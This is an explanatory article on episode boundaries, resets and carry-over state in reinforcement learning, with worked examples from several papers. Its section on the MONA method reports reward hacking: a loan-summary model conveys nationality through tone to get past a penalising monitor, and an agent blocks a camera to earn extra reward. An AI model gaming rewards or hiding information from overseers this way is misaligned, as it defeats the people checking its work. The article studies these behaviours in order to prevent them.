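# Episode Boundaries and Cross-Episode Dependence in Reinforcement Learning

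## What an episode is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers usually divide this process into episodes, such as one game of chess or one run through a maze. When an episode ends, the score for that attempt normally becomes final and the world resets to a starting position, but either can happen without the other. If the score becomes final but the world does not reset, the program's behaviour in one episode affects what it meets in the next, and the best behaviour "per episode" takes some care to define.

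### Agents, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and faces a new state. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. The natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action available in each state. A learning algorithm changes the policy as the agent gains experience.

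The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It is built around a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so if yesterday's work still affects today's results, today's state must contain some trace of it.

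The agent often cannot see the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. At each step the agent receives only an observation, which may be noisy, incomplete or even empty, while the full state still governs what happens.

The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, and the return is where episodes first enter the mathematics. If the interaction has a last step T, the return from step t is simply the sum of the rewards still to come:

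G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

Without a last step that sum can grow without limit (a reward of +1 at every step is enough). The standard remedy is to multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

In the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is "myopic". A myopic agent can still maximize its total reward if each action influences only the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto point out that when actions also change later states, pursuing the immediate reward can reduce access to future ones.

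### Who decides where an episode ends

An episode is usually defined as the stretch between an initial state and a terminal state. Hugging Face's online course page *Type of tasks* gives the example of Super Mario Bros, where an episode begins when a level launches and ends when the player dies or finishes the level. Sutton and Barto also include a reset, in which the environment returns to a standard starting state or to one drawn from a standard distribution of starting states. The next episode then begins independently of how the last one ended.

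In practice, whoever writes the environment decides which states are terminal, such as a particular chess position or a robot having fallen. Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for such environments, makes this choice explicit. According to its *Env* documentation, the environment returns two flags after every action. "Terminated" means that the agent has reached a terminal state of the task as its author specified it. "Truncated" means that a condition outside the task, typically a time limit, has cut the run short. The user has to call the reset function after either flag, so a programmer who follows these rules has little reason to distinguish endings from resets.

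Other descriptions distinguish starting an episode from resetting the environment. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (2020), which describes training environments built on a video-game engine, has a component called the Task that issues the reward and determines when episodes start and end. It says the simulation is "also typically" reset at the start of an episode, which leaves open the possibility that some episodes start without a reset.

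Formal definitions also differ in what they emphasize. Murphy defines an episodic task as one in which interaction stops at a terminal state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward; a new episode "may" then start from a fresh initial state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does not require a terminal state. It defines learning as episodic when the agent returns to a start state after at most a fixed number of actions, and contrasts this with an agent that never resets. *Deep SPI* (2025) makes the restart part of the process by including a special state from which the environment returns to its initial state with certainty. It separately notes that algorithms often stop adding up rewards when an episode ends. This cutoff is part of the algorithm's bookkeeping and does not change how the process runs.

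### Two kinds of boundary

An *objective boundary* is a point after which rewards no longer count towards the return of earlier actions. A *reset boundary* is a point at which the environment draws a fresh start state from a fixed distribution, whatever happened before. A designer can place an objective boundary anywhere without changing the environment, because it only affects how returns are calculated. Resets are harder to arrange outside a simulator, since someone has to restore the physical environment, for example by putting cups back in place in a kitchen.

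In chess, the return becomes final at the same boundary where the environment resets. After checkmate, nothing in the next game can change the result of this one, so the return is final. The players also set the pieces up again, and if the opponent remembers nothing, the new game doesn't depend on the old one. It therefore makes no difference which of these two events we call the end of the episode.

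Suppose a robot cleans the same house every day, and its designer adds up the reward for each day separately, so that nothing earned on Tuesday counts towards the return of Monday's actions. Midnight is then an objective boundary, and each day has a definite return. But nobody resets the house at midnight. If the robot sweeps crumbs under the sofa on Monday, they are still there on Tuesday, and anything it broke is still broken. Anything that persists across a boundary is *carry-over state*, and it makes Tuesday's starting conditions depend on the policy that ran on Monday.

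Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, use a home-cleaning robot to distinguish two ways of evaluating a learner. The first tests how well the robot cleans a messy home, starting each test with a mess drawn from the same distribution. The second measures how clean the home stays over the robot's whole working life. They note that the standard framework assumes a start state can be sampled at any time, and that typical implementations do this thousands or millions of times. They put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. If a person intervened only every few hours or days, resets would be 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps apart.

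Working robot systems already use separate intervals for episodes and environment resets. The method in *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) runs in short stretches that "essentially correspond to an episode", but the environment usually isn't reset after each one. In one real-world task, a stretch lasts 20 steps and an outside reset comes every 400 steps, so there are about twenty stretches per reset.

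*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training can suffer when the scene does not reset between tasks. Wu and colleagues trained robot-control models in simulation on pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. The scene reset before every task in the ordinary condition, and only after every 4 or every 32 tasks in the others, where each task otherwise began with the scene as the previous one had left it. Between resets, objects drifted apart and eventually out of the arm's reach, and success during training peaked just after each reset and then declined. One of the models, OpenVLA, finished training with a success rate of 65% under resets before every task, 37% under resets every 4 tasks and 0% under resets every 32. Part of this drop came from the arm, which also started each task where the last one had left it. Wu and colleagues count successes task by task, but the training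 objective they write down is a single discounted sum across tasks. The 80-step task is therefore a unit of measurement, but their formulas differ on whether it is also an objective boundary.

A reset can also occur without a boundary in the objective. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright, with the pole set back to vertical after every fall. One can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of +1 for every step without a failure, or treat all the attempts as a single continuing task with discounting and a reward of −1 at each fall. In the continuing task, the return includes later falls as well as the next one, even though the cart, the pole and the resets are the same. The choice does little harm here because the best policy under both schemes keeps the pole up for as long as possible.

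*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) describes an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward mainly for staying up and moving forward. The simulator stands the robot up again whenever it falls. When a fall also ends the episode, falling forfeits all later reward, so the robot does better by hopping. Farrahi and Mahmood kept the resets but counted reward across them. The robot could then get a high average reward by repeatedly diving forward, falling and being stood up again, because a dive is faster than a hop. They restored the intended behaviour by removing the constant reward for staying up and adding a penalty of 500 for each fall. They note that terminations and resets usually coincide but are "independent events", and that without resets, the first state of an episode depends on the last state of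 the one before.

### The carry-over game

A house is too complicated for exact calculation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides a much smaller example, adapted from the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the adapted version, which we can call the carry-over game, a single agent plays against its past self.

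Each episode consists of one choice, cooperate or defect. The state is the choice that the agent made in the previous episode, and the reward depends on both:

| Previous choice (the state) | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent's reward is −1/2, plus 1 if it cooperated last time, minus 1/2 if it cooperates this time. The agent observes nothing, not even its own last choice, so the game is a POMDP and a policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues use time-steps with a discount factor of 0 instead of the episodes described above. The returns are the same either way, because a return with discount 0 contains exactly one reward. The game has an objective boundary after every choice but no reset boundary, since the state always carries over to the next choice.

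Each defection raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current episode, as either row shows, and lowers it by 1 in the next, as either column shows. The objective does not count that later loss against the choice that caused it. An agent that always defects soon stays in the top left cell and averages −1/2 per episode, while one that always cooperates stays in the bottom right cell and averages 0. For agents that choose at random, the average changes linearly with the probability of defecting, so an agent that cooperates half the time averages −1/4.

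The first episode has no predecessor, so Krueger and colleagues draw its state at random with equal probability. In that episode, the defector's expected reward is 0 and the cooperator's is −1/2. Their expected totals are equal by the end of the second episode, and the cooperator is ahead from the third onwards.

If the environment drew the state at random before every episode instead of only the first, that would be a true reset, and the ranking would reverse. Always defecting would average 0 and always cooperating would average −1/2. The two versions have the same payoff table and the same rule that only the present reward counts, and differ only in where the state comes from.

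Krueger and colleagues designed the game to test learning algorithms that are meant to pursue only the present reward, and not every algorithm they tried learned to defect. But "the best policy per episode" is ambiguous even before any learning starts. Defecting earns more than cooperating in every episode, whatever state the episode begins in, so it is the best policy if the starting state is taken as given. Yet an agent that always defects earns less per episode than one that never does, so defecting is not the best policy if we compare average reward across episodes.

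## Episode boundaries set by the objective

The carry-over game has an objective boundary after every choice, but most tasks need boundaries in only a few places, such as the exit of a maze. A designer can put boundaries only where they are needed by letting the discount factor vary by transition.

### A discount for each transition

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities. The task consists of a set of policies to choose from, a reward function, a discount function and an "interest" function, which gives some states more weight than others. One environment can therefore serve many tasks. In the same office, one robot might have to reach the kitchen and another the conference room.

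The discount function γ(s, a, s′) assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each transition, meaning each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. This is a *transition-based discount*. If γ(t+1) stands for the discount on the transition from step t to step t+1, the return is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ(t+1)·R(t+2) + γ(t+1)·γ(t+2)·R(t+3) + …

If all the discounts are equal, this is the ordinary discounted return. If one of them is 0, every later reward is multiplied by 0 and drops out of the sum. The reward for that transition still counts, because the transition's discount applies only to later rewards, as the recursive form G(t) = R(t+1) + γ(t+1)·G(t+1) shows.

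A discount of 0 therefore creates an objective boundary. Whether the environment also resets there depends on the transition probabilities alone.

### The three-state chain

White's first example is a chain of three states, s1, s2 and s3. The agent starts in s1, moves left or right, and receives −1 for every step. It completes the task by moving right from s3, which takes it back to s1. With a discount of 1 everywhere, the penalties would add up forever, so White sets γ(s3, right, s1) = 0 and leaves the other discounts at 1. An agent that always moves right then has a return of −3 from s1, −2 from s2 and −1 from s3.

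The classical alternative adds a fourth state, called a terminal or absorbing state. The returns are the same, but the agent cannot leave this state. To begin another episode, the program has to "teleport" the agent to s1, which is not a transition in the model. In White's version, returning to s1 is an ordinary transition, so one unbroken process contains all the episodes.

One could also attach the discount to the state that the agent enters, whichever way it got there. In the chain this fails wherever one puts the 0. White shows it for an agent that moves right three times out of four, but the numbers are simpler if the agent always moves right after the move in question:

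| Move | Correct return | Discount 0 on entering s1 | Discount 0 on entering s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from s3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Right from s2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Left from s2 | −4 | −1 | −3 |

The agent can enter s1 by finishing or by turning back from s2, and a discount on s1 ends the return in both cases. From s2, turning back then gives a return of −1 and going on gives −2, so an agent that maximized this return would never finish from s2. A discount on s3 ends the return one step before the finish and fails to end it at the finish itself.

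State-based discounts work if the designer adds an artificial state between s3 and s1 and sets its discount to 0. White proves that adding states in this way can reproduce any transition-based discount. In the worst case, this takes one extra state per transition, or k·n² extra states for n states and k actions. A second task with different boundaries would need different extra states, so the environment would no longer be independent of the task.

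### The taxi

White's second example is a taxi on a small grid that must pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. Each step earns −1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, which earns 0. Turning adds a small penalty, which is larger for left turns than for right turns and doubles while the passenger is on board. White makes fetching the passenger a subtask by placing a boundary at the pickup, and compares three ways of implementing the boundary.

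The first is a hard boundary, with γ = 0 on the pickup transition. Rewards after the pickup don't count towards the approach, so the taxi takes the route with the smallest turn penalties and reaches the passenger facing north. It then has to make two left turns with the passenger on board, and the total reward for the trip is −8. The approach was still optimal under its own objective, because the direction the taxi faces at the pickup only affects rewards after it.

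With a soft boundary of γ = 0.1, a tenth of the later reward still counts. The taxi now makes an extra turn on the way and arrives facing east, so the rest of the trip needs only right turns. The total is −7.7. Both routes have the same number of moves, so their totals differ only because of the turns.

The third version assigns a discount of 0 to the state where the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board. The taxi enters this state when it picks the passenger up, but it can also drive away and come back. Each time it comes back, the boundary cuts off all later penalties. Going back gives a return of −2.6, which is better than the return from driving to the destination, so the taxi shuttles around the pickup point indefinitely and never delivers the passenger.

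The taxi's world is the same in all three versions. Moving or softening the boundary was enough to change the best policy, which a change in a constant discount often cannot do. To see why, average a policy's return over the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them in the long run. This average return equals the average reward plus γ times the average return one step later. The long-run frequencies are the same one step later, so

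average return = average reward / (1 − γ)

and every constant γ below 1 ranks policies in the same order. This is also the sense in which the cooperator beats the defector in the carry-over game, where γ = 0 and the average return is simply the average reward. The argument breaks down when γ varies between transitions, because it can then give more weight to some parts of the run than others.

### Boundaries set by the clock

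White's discounts depend on the transition but not on the time, so a boundary at midnight would require a clock in the state. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount depend on both. They end a task after H steps by setting the discount to 0 from the last of those steps onwards, and end it at a terminal state by setting the discount to 0 on every transition into that state. Neither change affects the rewards. For the cleaning robot's daily return, the discount must be 0 at each midnight and can be 1 at all other times.

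Chen and Allen also allow discounts above 1, provided that the sum of the weights on future rewards never exceeds a fixed bound. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy still exists. But the best action may now depend on the time as well as the state, so a table of values for n states grows to H·n entries. For setting episode boundaries, this generalization is mostly a convenience, since adding a clock to the state would have the same effect.

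### Termination and truncation

Most learning algorithms learn from a step before the full return is available. They keep an estimate v(s) of each state's value, which is the expected return from that state on. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move the estimate for s towards the target r + γ·v(s′). Researchers call this *bootstrapping* because the algorithm uses one estimate to correct another. At a true end such as checkmate, there is no future reward to estimate, so the target is just r.

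Time limits make the correct target less obvious. Training programs commonly stop a run after a fixed number of steps and reset the environment so that the agent encounters a wider variety of states. The last state before the reset may be an ordinary one. For example, a robot that was walking well at step 1,000 could have kept walking.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. In the first, the limit is part of the task, as when an agent must travel as far as possible in 300 steps. The target at the limit is then r, and the agent needs to observe the remaining time because the same position has a lower value with 3 steps left than with 200. Without that information, the agent faces a POMDP, since states that differ only in the time remaining look identical. In the second, the limit is only a training device, and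 the target should be r + γ·v(s′), as at any other step, a method called *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and every run starts in a random cell and ends after 3 steps or at a goal. They trained three versions of the same algorithm:

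- The standard version uses the target r at the time limit and cannot see the clock. It always heads for the nearest goal, even if there isn't enough time to reach it.
- The version that sees the clock goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put.
- The version with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the goal worth 50 from everywhere.

The second policy is optimal for a 3-step task and the third for a task without a limit, but the standard policy is optimal for neither. Away from the goals, a third of the standard agent's updates happen at the time limit and count future reward as zero, while the other two thirds include it, so the learned value is a mixture of the two. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49, but the formula that Pardo and colleagues derive gives a cell one step further away only about 31. If every update included future reward,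 the second cell would have a value of about 47.5.

In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two correct treatments lead to visibly different behaviour. An agent that could observe how many steps remained in a 300-step task learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance and would have ended in a fall. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping, using only runs of 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Across ten random seeds with 300-step training runs, partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed the standard method on both Hopper and a two-legged walker.

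Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found the same effect with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. The improvement was largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose runs reach the time limit more readily. This is expected, since the choice of target at the limit only matters if runs get that far.

Gymnasium's "terminated" and "truncated" flags let the learning algorithm choose which future value to use when an episode ends. It should use 0 after termination and its own estimate for the final state after truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two. The paper gives the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the race ends in termination, the best policy can cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash moments later.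 If it ends in truncation, the agent has to drive as if the race continued, so it is slower over the counted laps but safer at the finish.

The flags don't enforce any of this. An algorithm that treats truncation as termination creates an objective boundary at every time limit, whatever the author of the environment intended. There are in fact three targets that an algorithm could use when a time limit triggers a reset:

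| Target at the time limit | What the return includes |
|---|---|
| r | Nothing after the limit |
| r + γ·v(last state) | What would have followed without the reset |
| r + γ·v(new start state) | What actually follows, in the next run |

Only the first target makes the reset an objective boundary. With the other two, the return continues past the reset. The third target treats the reset as part of the environment, so the agent can benefit from it. Farrahi and Mahmood's Hopper did this by diving forward and letting the simulator stand it up again. The second target prevents this because the agent never learns from the jump between the last state and the new start state.

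The second target also has a weakness, because the reward after the limit is only an estimate. The Hopper agent could learn to hop for two hours from 200-step runs because hopping is repetitive, so the states after step 200 resemble those before it. If the later part of a task differs from the beginning, short runs from a fixed start may never reach it. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomizing the start states in such cases.

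### Boundaries inside a continuous task

Objective boundaries can also serve as a safety measure. In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designer would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, where an early action prepares a later one. For example, an agent that writes tests for its own code can first write trivial tests and then pass them easily. With *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to remove the incentive for such plans by putting an objective boundary after every step.

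A MONA agent chooses each action to maximize

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent's own later rewards do not appear, which is the same as setting γ = 0 after every step. To train a neural network in this way, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent act through a whole run, cut the recorded data into one-step "sub-episodes", add the approval and apply a standard update. The cuts exist only in the data. The environment doesn't reset at them, so the effects of the first step are still present in the second.

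The MONA objective has the same form as the bootstrapping target r + γ·v(s′), but an algorithm learns v(s′) from the rewards that followed, while the overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the true value of the next state under an optimal policy, the MONA agent's policy is optimal for the whole task. An overseer with perfect foresight could therefore impose the boundaries without reducing the agent's performance.

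One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues concerns loan applications. In the first step, a language model summarizes an application, and a second model penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the second step, the first model sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application. It receives +1 if its decision matches a stored label and −1 if not. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's income and expenses predict the label 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

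The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although its summaries almost never triggered a penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants, whose label was always "reject", in a more negative tone than Welsh ones, whose label was always "accept". When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's reward dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its reward. In this task the summary is the carry-over state. It reaches the second step under both methods, but under MONA the reward for the decision is not used to train the summary.

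This protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The discount was still 0, but the reward for the first step now depended on the outcome of the second. At the extreme, an overseer could play out the rest of the run, add up the rewards and give the total as approval, which would make MONA ordinary reinforcement learning. An objective boundary works as intended only if the designer keeps later rewards out of the reward function.

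Farquhar and colleagues also tested longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the run. It can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed two boxes in in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent did the former in 0.0% of cases and the latter in 99.9%. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit. This suggests that the boundaries change what the training rewards, as well as making the hack harder to discover.

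The approval in these runs came from a policy already known to solve the task properly, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

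Training can also use horizons between those of MONA and ordinary training, so that each action is credited with the rewards of the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent more competent but also more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues caution that neither trend holds in general. In their three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, because the first step with the higher reward happens to lead to the better ending, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and earns −91.

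## Episode boundaries set by resets

A reset changes the environment itself, unlike a discount of 0. In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang (2020) expresses the requirement that every episode start afresh as a condition on transition probabilities, adds a second condition on episode length, and derives several results from the two.

### Two conditions on the repeated task

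Huang distinguishes a task from the environment in which an agent learns it. The task, such as one game of chess, ends after finitely many steps. The learning environment repeats the task endlessly, and the whole loop is a single MDP. The agent spends one ordinary time step in a terminal state, receives a reward and goes on to the next episode. Terminal states can give different rewards, as a win and a loss do in chess.

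The first condition, *homogeneity*, concerns how episodes begin. All initial states must lead onward with the same probabilities, whatever action the agent takes there. Huang counts every state with those onward probabilities as terminal, and an episode is the stretch from one terminal state to the next. If s and s′ are terminal states and a and a′ are any two actions, then for every possible next state x

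P(x | s, a) = P(x | s′, a′)

A finished chess game fits this description. Whoever won, and whatever the players do next, the following position is the opening one.

The second condition, *finiteness*, is that under every policy an episode ends with probability 1 and has a finite mean length. A time limit guarantees this but isn't necessary. If every step has a one-in-ten chance of ending the episode, episodes can be arbitrarily long, but their mean length is 10 steps. The second requirement doesn't follow from the first, because an episode can be certain to end and still have an infinite mean length. Suppose it lasts 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite.

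The finiteness condition must hold for every policy, including the best and the worst. Without a time limit, the cart with the hinged pole fails this condition because a perfect policy may keep the pole up forever. White's three-state chain fails it because an agent that always moves left never completes the task. The chain also fails homogeneity, since the agent's first move from s1 affects where it goes next. Adding a state that always leads to s1 would fix the homogeneity failure. Huang's terminal states have the same role as the artificial states that White needed for state-based discounts, and Huang acknowledges that White considered this the inferior design.

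Each episode of the carry-over game is one step long, so the game meets the finiteness condition. It fails the homogeneity condition because the agent's choice becomes the next episode's state. The version that draws the state at random before every episode meets both conditions.

### Why homogeneity makes episodes independent

Suppose that the policy is fixed and an episode has just ended. Because the process is Markov, the past can affect the next episode only through the terminal state that the agent reached and the action it takes there. Homogeneity says that neither matters. The probability that the next episode runs through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on is

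P(s₁ | terminal) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

where each factor after the first already includes the policy's choice of action. None of the factors depends on earlier episodes. Successive episodes are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, and probability theorists call a process that restarts in this way *regenerative*.

The agent therefore has the same chance α of visiting a given state in every episode. The probability that it misses the state in k episodes and visits it in the next is (1 − α)ᵏ·α, as with repeated tosses of a biased coin. Huang uses this to show that the mean time between visits is at most the mean episode length divided by α. If the agent visits a state in a quarter of its episodes, and episodes last 100 steps on average, the mean time between visits is at most 400 steps.

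The argument holds only if the policy is fixed. During training, the algorithm updates the policy using the results of earlier episodes, so later episodes depend on earlier ones even if the environment resets perfectly. An agent's memory creates a similar dependence if it persists through the reset.

### A steady state under every policy

A *steady state* is a probability distribution over states that stays the same from one step to the next. Huang proves that an episodic learning process has exactly one steady state under every policy. The agent can get from any state it ever visits to any other such state within two episodes, by finishing the current episode and visiting the other state in the next. The mean time between visits is also finite, as shown above. By a standard theorem on Markov chains, these two facts imply a unique steady state, where each state's probability is 1 divided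 by the mean time between visits to it.

Researchers who study continuing tasks usually have to assume that a unique steady state exists. In a repeated episodic task, the resets guarantee it. This is hard to see in the classical model, where the agent eventually enters an absorbing state and stays there.

Even when the steady state is unique, the probabilities at a particular step may never settle to it. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, an episode ends at step 5,000 in every run, and the probabilities repeat in a cycle forever. Huang proves that they do settle if two of the possible episode lengths, such as 4 and 7, have no common factor greater than 1. If the only lengths are 4 and 6, episodes always begin on even-numbered steps, so the cycle continues forever.

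To see how long this takes in practice, Huang ran simulated robots with untrained policies and tracked the mean of each state variable across many runs. The means settled after about 2 average episode lengths for the one-legged Hopper and about 24 for the Humanoid. They didn't settle for HalfCheetah, whose episodes always last exactly 1,000 steps, because every run resets at the same time steps. This doesn't indicate a faulty reset, since the episodes can still be fully independent.

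The remedy is to add an idle step with no reward to the start of some episodes, so that an episode of n steps sometimes takes n + 1. Consecutive numbers share no factor greater than 1, so the probabilities always converge. The states keep the same values and relative frequencies. In a stronger version, the agent keeps idling with probability 1 − 1/(mean episode length) at each step, so the average wait is about as long as an average episode. The probabilities in Humanoid and HalfCheetah then both settled within 3 average episode lengths. After that point, taking a single step from each of many runs gives an unbiased sample, although about half of the sampled steps are idle.

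### Return per episode and reward per step

Huang also proves that under any policy

return per episode = average reward per step × mean episode length

where the return is undiscounted and all quantities are long-run averages. Over many episodes, the total reward is roughly the number of episodes times the mean return, and the total time is roughly the number of episodes times their mean length. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. The same result holds for restarting processes in general, as LibreTexts' *Renewal reward processes ensemble averages* explains: the reward per unit of time is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle.

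Huang's proof starts from a discount γ that can vary by state. In the steady state, the average reward equals the average of (1 − γ) times the value of the current state. With a constant γ, this is the earlier formula for the average return. If γ is 0 at terminal states and 1 elsewhere, only terminal states contribute to the average. The value of a terminal state is the return of the next episode, and the agent spends one step per episode in such a state.

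The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose that policy A earns a return of 10 in 10 steps and policy B earns 12 in 20 steps:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return per episode | 10 | 12 |
| Average reward per step | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total over 100 episodes | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total over 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 600 |

B is better per episode and A is better per step. The rankings differ because the policy controls the episode length, and finishing early lets the next episode start sooner. Carry-over state does not affect the rankings, since the resets in this example are perfect. "Lifetime return" is ambiguous until we know whether the run has a fixed number of episodes or steps.

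The two measures agree if resets carry a large enough penalty or take long enough. With a penalty c for each reset, A earns (10 − c)/10 per step and B earns (12 − c)/20. These rates are equal at c = 8, and B is better by both measures when c is larger. If resets take time instead, B is better by both measures when each reset takes more than 40 steps.

Learning algorithms also make this trade-off in practice. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated walking robots that the simulator reset whenever they fell or flipped over. In the continuing version of the tasks, each reset carried a 10-point penalty and later rewards still counted. Agents trained on this version scored higher on it than agents trained with the same algorithms on the episodic version. The higher-scoring agents chose actions that earned more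 reward but led to more frequent resets, as Farrahi and Mahmood's diving Hopper did. A larger penalty led to fewer resets and sometimes to a higher overall reward.

If the policy can't affect the episode length, both measures give the same ranking. This holds for HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. It also holds for another experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which each step had a fixed reset probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, regardless of state and action. Resets were therefore 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps apart on average under every policy.

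Agents learned much more easily with these random resets than with none. For three of the four algorithms, the resets more than quadrupled a swimming robot's improvement over random behaviour. Wan and colleagues found that resets helped by moving agents out of bad states they had failed to escape and by keeping them close to familiar states. Without resets, the recorded angle of the swimmer's front segment drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within a million steps, so the agent kept receiving new numbers for postures it had been in before.

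Changes in episode length also affect how fast an agent learns. Huang derives a formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return per episode fastest. The formula contains the factor (mean episode length − 1), which many algorithms treat as a constant and leave out. Leaving it out changes the size of an update but not its direction. In an experiment with Hopper, the mean episode length grew sevenfold during training, and gradient estimates without the factor were badly off after 100 updates.

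### What a practical reset can miss

Homogeneity applies to the whole state, but a reset function restores only what its programmer thought to include. Anything else that affects the next episode is carry-over state:

| Not covered by the reset | Effect on the next episode | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator variable, such as a joint's speed | The robot starts in the right pose but is already moving | Homogeneity |
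| Random-number generator | Its next numbers depend on how many the last episode used | Homogeneity |
| Files and caches | The agent can find earlier work | Homogeneity |
| Web pages | An earlier post or purchase is still there | Homogeneity |
| Human raters | They remember earlier answers or get tired | Homogeneity |
| Call to an outside service, with no time limit | The agent may wait forever | Finiteness |

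Letting the random-number generator run on across resets breaks homogeneity only technically, because a good generator's next numbers look unrelated to its previous ones. Restarting it from the same seed at each reset removes the carry-over, but every episode then has the same starting state and the same random events, so running more episodes provides no more information about the role of chance than running one.

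Web pages and raters can also change for reasons other than the agent's actions. A news site publishes new articles, and a rater gets tired after a hundred answers, regardless of their content. Homogeneity still fails, because the start of an episode depends on the date or on the number of earlier episodes.

A reset doesn't have to produce a clean environment. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents in environments where an earlier agent has already tried and failed to complete the task. Each environment is a saved copy of the machine as the earlier agent left it, in some cases with programs still running. Every test can start from the same saved state, so this is still a true reset. Homogeneity would fail only if the leftover state came from the preceding test.

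Incomplete resets are a practical problem in tests of language-model agents, which act through tools such as a command line or web browser. Each attempt at a task is an episode, and testers usually count it as a separate trial. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes a checklist for such tests, with an item on whether leftover data and state are fully cleared between runs.

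Test designers differ in how much they reset. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives each episode a new session, environment and workspace. The server may keep the model loaded between episodes, but it keeps no conversations. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) isolates the agent's files but leaves a network connection open, because the agent needs it to reach the model. The instructions forbid any other use of the network, but nothing prevents it.

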